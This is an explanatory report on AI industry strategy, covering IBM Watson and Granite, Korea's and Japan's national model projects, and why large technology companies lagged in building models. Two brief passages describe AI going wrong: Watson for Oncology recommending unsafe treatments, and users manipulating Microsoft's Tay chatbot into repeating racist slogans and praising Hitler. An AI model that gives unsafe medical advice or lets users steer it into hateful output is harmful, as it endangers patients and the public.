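IBM tried to sell an AI system as a product in its own right long before it gave models away. In February 2011 its Watson system beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the most successful players of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Watson was not a single large model. It answered a clue in about three seconds, as follows:

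1. It analysed the clue to find out what kind of answer it needed, such as a city or a president.
2. It searched stored encyclopedias, dictionaries and news articles for possible answers, often hundreds.
3. More than 100 scoring methods checked each one, for example by comparing dates or looking for passages that matched the clue.
4. A statistical model, trained on old clues with known answers, combined the scores into a probability.
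5. Watson pressed the buzzer if the probability was high enough.

IBM then turned to medicine. In 2012 the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas began building a Watson system to advise doctors, starting with leukaemia. The hospital extended its contract with IBM 12 times, and IBM's fees rose from $2.4 million to $39.2 million. By the time University of Texas auditors reported in late 2016, the project had cost $62 million and doctors were not using it to treat patients. The hospital had also moved to a new medical records system, and nobody had adapted the Watson project to it.

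The auditors mainly criticised how MD Anderson had bought and managed the project, and expressly did not judge the technology, so the project's failure is only partial evidence about Watson. Better evidence comes from Watson for Oncology, a separate product that IBM developed with the Memorial Sloan Kettering hospital in New York. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described unsafe and incorrect recommendations by the system. In one example, it suggested a drug that can cause serious bleeding for a hypothetical patient who was already bleeding heavily.

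### Why the method did not carry over

Nearly every *Jeopardy!* clue has one short correct answer, and about 95% of those answers are titles of Wikipedia articles, so Watson could look for a title that fit the clue. A doctor choosing a cancer treatment has to weigh the chance of a cure against side effects, other illnesses and what the patient wants, and several choices may be reasonable.

IBM also had thousands of old clues with known answers to train on. Medicine has no equivalent, because a patient gets one treatment and nobody sees how the others would have worked. Watson for Oncology learned largely from cases that Sloan Kettering's doctors made up, ranging from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. It therefore learned those doctors' preferences, which doctors at other hospitals did not always share. Doctors at an Indian hospital agreed with its advice in 93% of breast cancer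 cases, and doctors at a South Korean hospital agreed in about two-thirds of colon cancer cases, though agreement does not show that the advice helped patients.

Medical records were also harder to interpret than quiz clues, which are complete sentences written for strangers. The records are full of abbreviations, gaps and contradictions. Counting the passages that support an answer works well for trivia but badly for medicine, where one large trial can overturn a hundred older papers.

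IBM set up a Watson Health division in 2015 and spent about $4 billion buying companies with medical data and software. In January 2022 it agreed to sell most of the division to the investment firm Francisco Partners, reportedly for just over $1 billion. The buyer renamed the business Merative.

### Granite, and what IBM charges for

In May 2023 IBM reused the Watson name for watsonx, a set of tools for building, running and monitoring AI, including other companies' models. It released Granite, its own family of models, that September. Since 2024 IBM has released its main Granite language models under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows commercial use without a fee.

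Granite 4.0, from October 2025, uses a design similar to Nemotron 3's, with nine Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer in the hybrid versions. IBM said this could cut memory use by more than 70% for long texts and many simultaneous users. The main models were:

| Model | Parameters | Active | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-Small | 32 billion | 9 billion | Hybrid, mixture of experts |
| H-Tiny | 7 billion | 1 billion | Hybrid, mixture of experts |
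| H-Micro | 3 billion | 3 billion | Hybrid |
| Micro | 3 billion | 3 billion | Attention only, for software that can't run the hybrids |

The newer Granite 4.2 comes in versions with 3, 8 and 30 billion parameters, and the largest can take in 512,000 tokens, according to *IBM lance Granite 4.2*. At two bytes per parameter, the largest takes up 60 gigabytes and fits on one high-end GPU, while Ergo needs a whole server. IBM's *granite-4.2-30b* page lists support for 12 languages. IBM is selling to companies that want to run routine work on their own machines, and a small model is often enough for that.

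Banks and governments also want somebody to be responsible if a model causes trouble. IBM offers several kinds of assurance:

- **Indemnity:** if somebody sues a customer because Granite's output infringes their intellectual property, IBM covers the claim without a cap. This applies to Granite on IBM's paid watsonx.ai service, and not to people who just download the weights.
- **Signing:** IBM attaches a cryptographic signature to the Granite 4.0 files. A user can check it to confirm that the files came from IBM and that nobody has changed them. It doesn't show that the model works well.
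- **Certification:** Granite's development process is certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Outside auditors check that a company assesses risks, assigns responsibility and keeps records. They do not certify the model's answers.

The indemnity fits the complement argument best, because the weights are free and the protection comes with a paid service. IBM also sells software for customers who want to keep their work private. In October 2026 it announced a version of Bob, its programming assistant, that customers can run on their own premises (IBM, 2026).

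### The Ethics Board and watsonx.governance

IBM's AI Ethics Board, made up of staff from research, law, privacy and the business units, reviews the company's projects. Each unit has a representative who handles ordinary questions and sends difficult cases to the board. A committee of senior executives oversees the board. IBM used this structure before it stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition in 2020. The board's members work for IBM and it does not routinely publish its decisions, so outsiders can't tell how often it stops a profitable project.

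IBM sells a related kind of oversight through watsonx.governance, released in December 2023. The software keeps a factsheet for each model, recording its purpose, data, test results and who approved it. It also monitors models in use. For example, it can alert a bank's staff when one group's loan approval rate, divided by another's, drops below a chosen limit, often 0.8. If the model approves 45% of applicants from one group and 60% from the other, the ratio is 0.75. Staff still have to find out why the rates differ and decide whether the difference is fair.

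The software also works with models from OpenAI, Amazon and others, so IBM can profit from AI it did not build. This weakens the case for spending heavily on Granite, because other companies' free models also raise demand for governance tools.

### What a transparency score measures

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, led by Stanford researchers, gave IBM 95 out of 100, the highest score in the index's history, compared with an average of about 41 for the 13 companies. The index checks whether developers disclose 100 pieces of information, such as where their data came from, how much computing they used and how they test for risks. IBM was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it.

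Developers usually say least about how they make their models. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which did not include IBM, ten developers earned on average 62% of the points for describing their models' capabilities, but 20% for data and 17% for computing. IBM's disclosures in these areas are useful to researchers and to customers worried about copyright.

The index does not measure whether a model is accurate, fair or safe. A developer that clearly describes weak safety tests can score higher than a careful developer that publishes little. Scores also depend on whether a company cooperates. In 2025, seven of the companies wrote their own reports, while the index's team compiled the other six from what it could find. The reports date from May and June, before IBM released Granite 4.0, so IBM's score is weak evidence about its newer models.

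IBM also gives up less by being open than a leading lab would. Few competitors would want to copy a 30-billion-parameter model that trails the frontier, while OpenAI's training methods would be very valuable to its rivals. IBM sells software for documenting AI, so documenting its own models thoroughly is good advertising.

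## Korean and Japanese companies building national models

Nvidia and IBM give models away to sell other products. In South Korea and Japan, companies build models partly because their governments don't want to depend on American or Chinese ones. Officials call such a model national or "sovereign", which can mean several things:

- The model writes the local language well and knows local law and customs. Developers can get most of this by training a foreign open-weight model further on local text.
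- Data stays under local control. For this, a hospital or ministry has to run the model on servers it trusts, which it can do with any model it can download.
- No foreign supplier can cut off access. Downloaded weights with a permissive licence keep working, but nobody has to publish the next version.
- The country knows what went into the model and can build the next one itself. Of the four aims, only this one requires training from scratch, which means starting with random parameters instead of another developer's.

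Even a model trained from scratch usually depends on Nvidia's chips.

### Korea's competition

South Korea launched a contest in June 2025 to build a national model that would reach at least 95% of the performance of the leading global models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). How close a model comes to the leaders depends heavily on the test used, as with Amazon's Ergo.

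The Ministry of Science and ICT chose five of 15 consortia, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, the startup Upstage and NC AI, which belongs to a games company. It gave them rented processors and training data, and planned to eliminate teams about every six months until two were left. Digital Today reported that some in the industry thought the internet company Kakao was not chosen because of its partnership with OpenAI, although SK Telecom, which had invested in Anthropic, was chosen.

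The three teams that have lasted longest all use a mixture of experts. The last column applies the usual six operations per active parameter per token:

| Model | Total parameters | Active | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LG K-EXAONE | 236 billion | 23 billion | 11 trillion | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |
| SK Telecom A.X K1 | 519 billion | 33 billion | 10 trillion | 2.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Upstage Solar Open | 102 billion | 12 billion | 19.7 trillion | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |
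| SK Telecom A.X K2 (second round) | 688 billion | 33 billion | 8.5 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |

Each model took between 20% and 30% of the computing that Microsoft used for MAI-Base-1. SK Telecom had an allowance of 512 Nvidia B200 processors for about 70 days and chose the size of A.X K2 to fit it, according to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

### Why Naver was out

On 15 January 2026 the ministry announced that LG had won the first round with 90.2 points out of 100, against an average of 79.7. The ministry eliminated NC AI for weak benchmark results and disqualified Naver, which had passed the benchmarks, for lack of originality.

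The test of originality had technical, policy and ethical parts, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). The technical part required a team to train the whole model from scratch with its own design, data and training process, though it could use open-source tools. The policy part required that no outside licence limit Korea's control of the model. The ethical part required the team to be open about its use of other people's work and to follow the licences on that work.

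Naver's model, HyperCLOVA X Seed 32B Think, used a vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen. An encoder turns images or sound into numbers that a language model can process. Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project as Naver Cloud Fails to Advance* gives a transcript of the briefing, in which the vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, said that using an outside encoder was common. The problem was that Naver had left the encoder's weights unchanged. Naver replied that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed part was small, but the evaluation had already ended. It accepted the decision and did not try again.

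Naver clearly broke the rule about weights, but the practical harm is less obvious. The encoder's licence let Naver keep using it, and Naver could have replaced it without rebuilding the language model. Lee Kyung-jeon, a professor at Kyung Hee University, told Digital Today that what matters is the right to modify and operate a model, which doesn't require training it from scratch. But the ministry wanted teams that had learned to do all the training themselves, and a borrowed encoder counts against Naver by that standard.

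### How to tell whether weights are copied

Investigators can compare two models' parameters using cosine similarity. For two lists of numbers **a** and **b**, this is:

**cos = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)**

*Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* (Lee, 2026) reports that an analysis found a similarity of 99.51% between Naver's encoder and Qwen's, and that Naver admitted using Qwen's. The measure, cosine similarity, compares two lists of numbers by multiplying the numbers in matching positions, adding the results and dividing to adjust for the lists' overall size. Identical lists score 1, or 100%, and long, unrelated lists that are centred on zero score about 0.

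The head of another startup used the same measure to wrongly accuse Upstage of copying Solar Open from a Chinese model, GLM-4.5-Air. Some parameters in the two models were about 97% similar, but these were normalization parameters, which typically start at 1 and stay positive. Two unrelated lists of numbers with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 would have a similarity of about 1 ÷ (1 + 0.2²), or 96%. Upstage showed its training records in public, and the accuser apologised.

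Foreign models can also influence a domestic model that copies none of their weights. SK Telecom trained A.X K2 from scratch, but most of its English web text came from collections led by Nvidia's, and some of its synthetic data came from other developers' open models. A.X K2 also uses DeepSeek's method for handling long texts, in which a small indexer scores the earlier tokens and the main attention layer uses only the 2,048 highest-scoring ones, or 1.6% of a 128,000-token text. With this change, the model's score on a long-text benchmark stayed almost the same, at 62.99 against 62.80.

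Korea's rule forbids foreign weights, such as the Chinese ones in one part of Naver's model, but allows a model to learn habits and facts from foreign models, as all parts of A.X K2 may have done. The rule is workable because experts can check training logs for copied weights far more easily than they can trace where a model's knowledge came from. But it tests who did the training, and is a much weaker test of how independent the resulting model is.

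### The second round and the objection

The startup Motif Technologies joined in February to fill the empty place. In August the ministry eliminated it, even though its Motif 3 had the best benchmark results. Motif 3 scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, and ranked tenth in the world, according to Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI* *model project*. Motif objected and asked for the full scores, which 최, 안 and 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*, report as follows:

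| Team and model | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom, A.X K2 | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage, Solar Open2 | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG, K-EXAONE 2.0 | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif, Motif 3 | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Without the user scores, Motif would have come second with 51.7 points, and LG would have come last with 50.1. The 49 specialists and 185 members of the public on the user panel could see which company had made each model. This may have helped LG and SK Telecom, which are well known in Korea, though Upstage also did much better than Motif. The ministry chose to show the names because people can often identify a model from its answers.

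Giving usability so much weight was defensible, since the state wanted models that businesses would use. Money Today (2026) reports that the expert panel's points for practical use rose from 10 to 15 after the first round, with the teams' agreement. Benchmarks had problems too. An American data company had offered the teams ways to raise particular scores, according to 서 (2026), in *[단독] 과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야*. Artificial Analysis found no sign of systematic memorisation, but it sees only a model's answers, not how a team trained it.

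LG had lost its lead since January. Its co-head of research, Lim Woo-hyung, said LG had to make its model much larger to compete with frontier models, even if the gains looked modest at this stage, according to *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"* (안 and 서, 2026). SK Telecom benefited sooner from a larger model. A.X K2 beat A.X K1 by an average of 32.2 percentage points on 14 benchmarks, with fewer training tokens.

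### The third round, and a second project

LG, SK Telecom and Upstage now have about 1,000 B200 processors each, and the ministry expects to choose two finalists in February 2027. It may hide the companies' names during the evaluation this time, but has not confirmed the format. 이 (2026) reports in *독파모 3차 평가 '블라인드' 전환하나…인프라 확보 착수* that a state-backed standards body reissued a call on 20 November for computers to run a blind test. The standards body asked for 2,256 gigabytes of processor memory, the amount in 16 Nvidia H200s, and barred clouds run by the competing teams or their affiliates.

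The government has decided that the competition can't produce a frontier model. From 2027 it plans to put 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) into a separate project, mostly for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors, according to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026). Companies would have to add private money. Ryu said that matching the big American companies was unrealistic and that the goal was to come close to China's best open models (안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*).

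The new project's larger scale is a sensible correction. The ministry values 1,000 processors for six months at about 40 billion won, or $30 million, per team. That is enough to learn how to train a large model, but Microsoft used 16,000 processors for MAI-Base-2. The government first considered giving the new project to the competition's two winners. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told parliament in October that it switched to an open call because giving them ten times as much support would have looked like favouritism.

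Naver has also returned to state-backed AI. In September, its consortium won a project to build a cybersecurity model, with up to 256 B200 processors for ten months, according to The Korea Times (2026).

### Samsung's Gauss

Samsung Electronics leads none of these teams, though like Naver it signed international AI safety commitments in 2024. It announced its own Gauss models in November 2023, six months after it restricted employees' use of ChatGPT because some had pasted confidential code into it. Staff use Gauss to write code, translate and summarize documents without sending company secrets outside, a narrower aim than building a national model. Gauss2, from November 2024, comes in three sizes, the largest of which is a mixture of experts, but Samsung hasn't disclosed their parameter counts. Samsung's phones rely on Google's Gemini for many of their AI features.

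### Japan's companies

Japan has not held a single national contest, and its companies have taken more varied routes:

| Company and model | Parameters | Origin | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTT, tsuzumi 2 | 30 billion | From scratch | Private use by hospitals, banks and local governments |
| SoftBank, Sarashina | 70 billion; largest about 460 billion | From scratch | Japanese business services |
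| NEC, cotomi | 13 billion in the first version | Developed in-house | Business documents and agents |
| Fujitsu, Takane | 104 billion in the model it builds on | Adapted from Command R+, by Canada's Cohere | Companies with confidential data |
| Rakuten, Rakuten AI 3.0 | About 700 billion | Apparently adapted from DeepSeek V3 | Rakuten's shopping and other services |

NTT kept tsuzumi 2 small enough to run on one GPU. At one byte per parameter it takes up 30 gigabytes, so a local government can keep it in its own building. SoftBank made its largest Sarashina model by copying parts of a finished 70-billion-parameter model to create experts, then training them further, which takes much less computing than starting from scratch. SoftBank also owns part of OpenAI and sells OpenAI's technology in Japan.

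Fujitsu says openly that it builds its language model, Takane, by fine-tuning Cohere's model on Japanese and business material. Takane handles Japanese well, and customers can run it privately to keep control of their data. But Fujitsu would still need Cohere to supply a much better base model.

Rakuten's case is harder to classify. Its first public model, in 2024, openly adapted a French one, Mistral 7B, and added Japanese words and characters to its vocabulary so that Japanese text needed fewer tokens. In March 2026, Rakuten released the much larger Rakuten AI 3.0, which it presented as a high-performance Japanese model. Users then noticed that the model's configuration file listed DeepSeek V3's architecture. The two models are also the same size, which suggests but doesn't prove that they share weights. Rakuten had credited the open-source community in general terms. If the weights do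 come from DeepSeek, Rakuten AI 3.0 relies far more on Chinese training than the model for which Korea disqualified Naver.

Rakuten developed the model with support from GENIAC, a programme that Japan's economy ministry started in February 2024. GENIAC pays part of the computing costs of selected projects and does not require them to train models from scratch. In its first round, Preferred Elements trained a 100-billion-parameter model from scratch, while the startup ABEJA trained Mistral's Mixtral further in Japanese. Supporting both let Japan compare the two methods, but it also means that the "domestic" models GENIAC funds can be built on foreign ones.

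Like Korea, Japan is now moving towards one large project. The government planned to provide about ¥1 trillion over five years from fiscal 2026 for a domestic model that could also control robots and machines. SoftBank, NEC, Honda and Sony reportedly formed a company in April 2026 to build it, aiming for about a trillion parameters.

### Train a national model or adapt an open one?

Adapting an existing model takes far less compute than training a new one. Nvidia used about 10 billion tokens of text to improve Nemotron 3.5 Super's performance in Indian languages. The model has 12 billion active parameters, so this took about 7.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Training A.X K2 took more than 2,000 times as many. For a company that wants a Korean or Japanese assistant on its own servers, adapting an existing model is nearly always the better choice.

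People may also ignore a national model once something better is available. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, expects that if the planned frontier model succeeds, companies and public bodies will choose it over the competition's winners, and doubts that Korea needs both (Lee (2026), in *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*).

The best argument for training from scratch is that developers might stop releasing open models, or release them with licences or hidden behaviour that a government can't accept. A country that has only adapted models would then need years to catch up. SK Telecom's progress from A.X K1 to A.X K2 suggests that the Korean teams have already gained some of the skill needed to train their own. In this view, a national model is insurance, and it costs little compared with what Microsoft or Amazon spends.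 But it only works if the team could build a good replacement when needed, which favours one well-funded effort over several small ones. Hospitals and ministries can use adapted models in the meantime.

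## Why rich technology companies fell behind in building models

Korean and Japanese developers trail the frontier partly because they have far less computing. Microsoft, Amazon and Apple had no such excuse. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, each was already spending many times OpenAI's entire budget on buildings and equipment:

| Capital spending | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $63.6 billion | $52.7 billion | $83.0 billion |
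| Microsoft (years to June) | $23.9 billion | $28.1 billion | $44.5 billion |
| Apple (years to September) | $10.7 billion | $11.0 billion | $9.4 billion |

OpenAI reportedly spent about $540 million in 2022, including salaries. Amazon's capital spending reached that amount every three days. Anthropic had raised only about $700 million by then. By 2024, OpenAI was reportedly spending about $9 billion a year, and Anthropic expected to use up about $2.7 billion in cash. The table overstates what the big companies had available for AI, since Amazon's figures include warehouses and most of its servers were for paying customers. Still, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said only that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, and any of the three companies could have paid several times that.

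GPT-4 scored 86.4% on the MMLU exam in March 2023. Amazon's Nova Pro scored 85.9% 21 months later, and Apple's server model scored 80.2% in June 2025. Amazon lagged less on other tests, such as MATH, where Nova Pro equalled a score that GPT-4o had reached seven months earlier. Microsoft's MAI-1-preview, released in August 2025, ranked behind models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI on LMArena, according to Dataconomy (2025).

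### Six explanations

Two of the usual explanations come from research on older industries. In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), Clayton Christensen studied disk drive makers that lost their markets to firms selling smaller drives. The established makers knew how to build small drives, but their best customers didn't want them and the profits were lower, so managers put the money elsewhere. People often stretch this into the claim that companies avoid products that would hurt their existing ones. If that claim holds for chatbots, the company with the most profitable threatened product should be the slowest, and it should have good models in its laboratories that it doesn't sell.

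Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark, in *Architectural Innovation* (1990), studied makers of the machines that print circuits on chips. The leading makers repeatedly lost their lead when the parts of the machine stayed much the same but the way they fitted together changed. A firm usually has a team for each part, and the teams learn what to tell each other about the old design, then keep sharing the same information after the design changes. For AI, this predicts that large technology companies will have competent teams that are divided along the lines of their older products and can't combine their work.

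The other four explanations are more specific to AI:

- Divisions compete for chips, and those with paying customers win. The people building the model should then have too few processors even while the company buys huge numbers.
- A famous company has more to lose than a startup from a chatbot that misleads or insults people. It should build good models and then hold them back.
- The best researchers prefer startups. The companies that lose the most researchers should end up with the worst models.
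- A partner's model is good enough to sell, so a second one isn't urgent. Companies with a partner should start late and speed up when the partner becomes a competitor.

### What happened to Alexa

Amazon launched its voice assistant Alexa in 2014 and had sold more than half a billion Alexa devices by 2024. In September 2023 it demonstrated a new version based on a large language model, but did not release it for another 18 months. For *How Amazon blew Alexa's shot to dominate AI*, Goldman (2024) interviewed more than a dozen former employees about the delay.

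The old Alexa used many small models and thousands of hand-written rules to turn a command such as "turn on the lights" into an action. Its staff, about 10,000 people at the peak, worked in large separate groups for the home, music, shopping and so on. When a central team began building one language model for all of them, each group wanted to fine-tune it for its own commands. But training it on music requests could make it worse at controlling lights. One scientist described tuning it for 12 groups as "almost a lottery". Henderson and Clark describe a very similar problem.

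Alexa's huge number of users also helped less than outsiders expected. People had learned to give it short commands, so Amazon had few real conversations to train on and had to generate artificial ones. The former staff said the company insisted on using its own data labellers, who were slow. Amazon had collected about 1 million examples for fine-tuning and pre-trained its model on 3 trillion tokens, while Meta had used 10 million examples and 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.

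They also complained that most of their chips were Nvidia A100s, a generation behind the best available. The model had 100 billion parameters. If all of them were active, the usual rule of thumb gives:

**C ≈ 6 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹² = 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations**

An A100 that sustains 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take 4 million hours to do this, so 5,000 of them would need about 33 days. At $2 an hour, the run would cost $8 million, or 0.015% of Amazon's capital spending in 2023. Experiments and failed runs would add to the cost, but Amazon could clearly afford a much bigger model. The shortage came from how it divided its chips. According to the former staff, Amazon put its cloud business, particularly Bedrock, first after ChatGPT's launch. The cloud business earns much of Amazon's profit, while Alexa reportedly lost billions of dollars a year.

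Amazon told Goldman that these accounts were out of date. It said it had hundreds of thousands of AI chips and denied that Alexa had low priority. It also denied the former employees' claim that privacy concerns had kept the Alexa team from using Anthropic's Claude, but declined to show how the team was using it. Amazon's total number of chips doesn't address the complaint, which was about Alexa's share of them. Many of the sources had left within the previous six months, so their information was fairly recent. But they spoke anonymously, some had lost their jobs, and each had seen only part of the project.

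Caution played some part too. One former employee said that the new Alexa had failed Amazon's criteria for release, and a former manager said it was very hard to make such a model safe enough. But the new Alexa was also slow. Reuters reported in August 2024 that versions using Amazon's own models sometimes took six or seven seconds to respond, and that Amazon was turning to Claude. That November, an internal memo seen by Fortune (2024) still called the delay a critical issue.

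The new assistant, Alexa+, reached its first customers in March 2025 and became available across the US in February 2026, 29 months after the demonstration. It uses both Claude and Amazon's own models. Amazon says that people have two to three times as many conversations with it as with the old Alexa, but this is weak evidence that it is better, since people also talk more when they have to repeat themselves. Some early users found it slower and less reliable at simple commands.

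### Google and Meta as a test

Google's parent company and Meta each spent about $31 billion on capital projects in 2022, more than Microsoft and less than Amazon. Google and Meta built leading models themselves, so a factor that affected them just as much can't be the main reason the others fell behind.

Google had the most to fear from chatbots because they threatened its search advertising. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, in 2017. By 2021 it had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but did not release it. In April 2022 it described PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that was probably better than anything OpenAI had published. Google released its Bard chatbot only after ChatGPT's success, merged its two AI laboratories in April 2023 and launched the first Gemini models that December. Fear of damaging its search business or its reputation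 probably delayed Google's products by a year or more, but it did not stop Google from building the models. Amazon's Alexa team, by contrast, had a model that Goldman's sources described as far from the state of the art.

Google and Meta also lost many of their best researchers but didn't fall behind. All eight inventors of the transformer left Google, and most of the people behind Meta's first Llama model left Meta. The size of the team that stays may matter more than the number who leave. Google and Meta had built large AI research laboratories since about 2013, while Apple and Amazon, as Goldman points out, had invested too little in language model experts and processors.

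Meta had two other advantages. It had no cloud customers competing for its chips, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said that it had spare chips because it bought extra in 2022 for recommending short videos. It also had no partner's model to rely on. Its Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, was 71 days behind the best closed models, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). SemiAnalysis found a larger gap. On its average of four tests, scaled so that the best score of the period was 100, the model scored 86, and open models did not catch up with GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December 2024.

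Money, chips and an in-house laboratory had made a leading model possible for Meta, but they did not guarantee that its later models would be as competitive. Its next family, Llama 4, disappointed in 2025, and Zuckerberg hired a new team at great expense. In July 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored 51 on a general index, compared with 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026).

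Reliance on a partner explains Microsoft's case very well, particularly because its contract with OpenAI also limited what it could build. It can't explain Apple's slow start or Amazon's, since Amazon first invested in Anthropic ten months after ChatGPT's launch. For those two, the stronger explanations are small research teams and managers who gave other work priority for chips and money. The structure of the original Alexa and Siri products explains much of their delay, but less of the weakness of Amazon's Nova models, which a central group trained.

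Competition with cloud customers for chips makes a good model expensive to build, though Google has cloud customers too and has still built one. In January 2026, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors that Azure would have grown by more than 40%, rather than 39%, if Microsoft had given it all the newest processors instead of keeping some for its own products and research. Managers can see that lost growth at once, while the benefit of training a better model is uncertain and comes later.

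Five companies are too few to show how much each cause contributed, especially because several causes reinforce one another. For example, a company with a good partner has less reason to take chips away from its customers.

### How far behind they are now

On 3 December 2026, Raschka put Ergo about six months behind the best closed models. Ergo scored 323 on a general index, and the first publicly available closed model to score at least that much, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, came out 177 days earlier. By December, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model, scored 337 and was 93 days behind.

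The index comes from Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, which estimates ability using item response theory, a method from school testing. In its simplest form, the chance P that a model gets a question right is:

**P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − b))**

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. If they are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%, and if the ability is higher by 1, it is 73%. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. Two models tested on different tests can then be placed on the same scale, as long as enough other models were tested on both. This makes it possible to compare models over several years, even though developers keep replacing tests that have become too easy.

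There are good reasons to think that Ergo's real lag is longer:

- Laboratories may have reached the same score earlier with models they had not released, as Raschka notes.
- Open models tend to do better on public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found them four to six months behind on public ones but eight to ten months behind on private ones.
- One average hides large differences between kinds of work. On FrontierML, a test of machine learning tasks, Amazon reports 24.5 for Ergo, above the 16.9 of Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 but far below the 57.5 of Opus 5.5.

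Epoch AI uses a different index and finds that the best open models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. That is consistent with Raschka's result, since Ergo was not the best open model.

Microsoft keeps the weights of its MAI models private, so Raschka's comparison leaves them out. The nearest equivalent is log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error that Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed for comparing labs. MAI-Base-2 scored 0.819, and OpenAI's newest models score below 0.8. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's figure has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. At that rate, the gap of at least 0.019 puts Microsoft at least six weeks behind.

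The release dates suggest a longer lag. Microsoft finished pre-training MAI-Base-2 in October, and its main claim is that the model roughly matches the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July. That puts Microsoft more than three months behind, not counting the time needed for post-training. The score is also not really independent, because Microsoft reported it and the test text comes from OpenAI's codebase. A model that is good at predicting code may do better on this test than on other work.

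| Model | Date | Measure | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Pro | December 2024 | MMLU; MATH | 21 months; 7 months |
| Apple's server model | June 2025 | MMLU | 27 months |
| Microsoft MAI-Base-2 | October 2026 | Release of a similar OpenAI model | More than 3 months |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 6 months |

Apple has published no comparison with competitors for its 2026 models, so they can't be placed in the table.

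A six-month lag also corresponds to a larger difference in log-perplexity than it used to. Before February 2026, OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year, according to Cotra and Denain. At the new rate, it falls by 0.078 in six months, which would have taken three and a half years at the old rate. Judged by the MATH benchmark, Amazon was about as many months behind in 2024 as it is now, so the difference in ability may well be larger today.

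### Why they improved in 2026

Amazon clearly improved on its position of a year earlier. In late 2025, its previous flagship Nova model ranked 79th on LMArena, according to *Amazon's bet that AI benchmarks don't matter*. Rohit Prasad, who then led Amazon's model work, said in Sources' *Amazon's anti-benchmark AI bet* (2025) that "none of these benchmarks are real" unless everyone uses the same training data and the tests stay secret. That is a fair criticism of exam-style benchmarks, but LMArena ranks models by users' votes, so leaked answers can't explain Nova's low rank.

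Cheaper training is one possible reason for the improvement, though Amazon and Microsoft could already afford to train good models in 2023, and the leaders benefit from cheaper training too. Developers have published many ways to save computing, and smaller companies such as Moonshot have come close to the frontier. Artificial Analysis counted six labs with a model above 50 on its index in mid-July 2026, up from two in early June. Microsoft, however, used nearly four times as much computing for MAI-Base-2 as for its predecessor. Suleyman told developers in June that "intelligence is now a function of compute", according to Microsoft AI. If he is right, the main change at Microsoft was its willingness to give its own researchers more computing.

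The end of the contract limits explains the timing at Microsoft. The company announced its Superintelligence team within days of the new OpenAI agreement in October 2025 and released MAI-Thinking-1 about seven months later. Suleyman had already led Microsoft AI for a year and a half before the agreement, so a new leader alone had not been enough.

New leadership is the better explanation at Amazon, because no contract had held the company back. Work on the system behind Ergo began about a month after Peter DeSantis took charge, and Amazon then cut most of the Nova range to concentrate on it. The new managers, narrower plan and extra resources came at about the same time, so it is unclear which mattered most.

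## How Microsoft decides what to release, and the Bing Chat launch

One common explanation for why large technology companies were slow to release chatbots is that they feared for their reputations, and Microsoft had more reason to than most. In March 2016 it released Tay, a Twitter chatbot meant to talk like a teenager and learn from the people it talked to. Users discovered that Tay would repeat whatever they told it to, and fed it racist slogans. Within a day Tay was praising Hitler, and Microsoft took it offline. Peter Lee, a Microsoft research executive, apologised and said that the company had tested Tay under many conditions but had overlooked this kind of attack.

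Over the next few years Microsoft built a system for checking AI products before release. The launch of Bing Chat in February 2023 was the system's first big public test.

### Who can hold back a product

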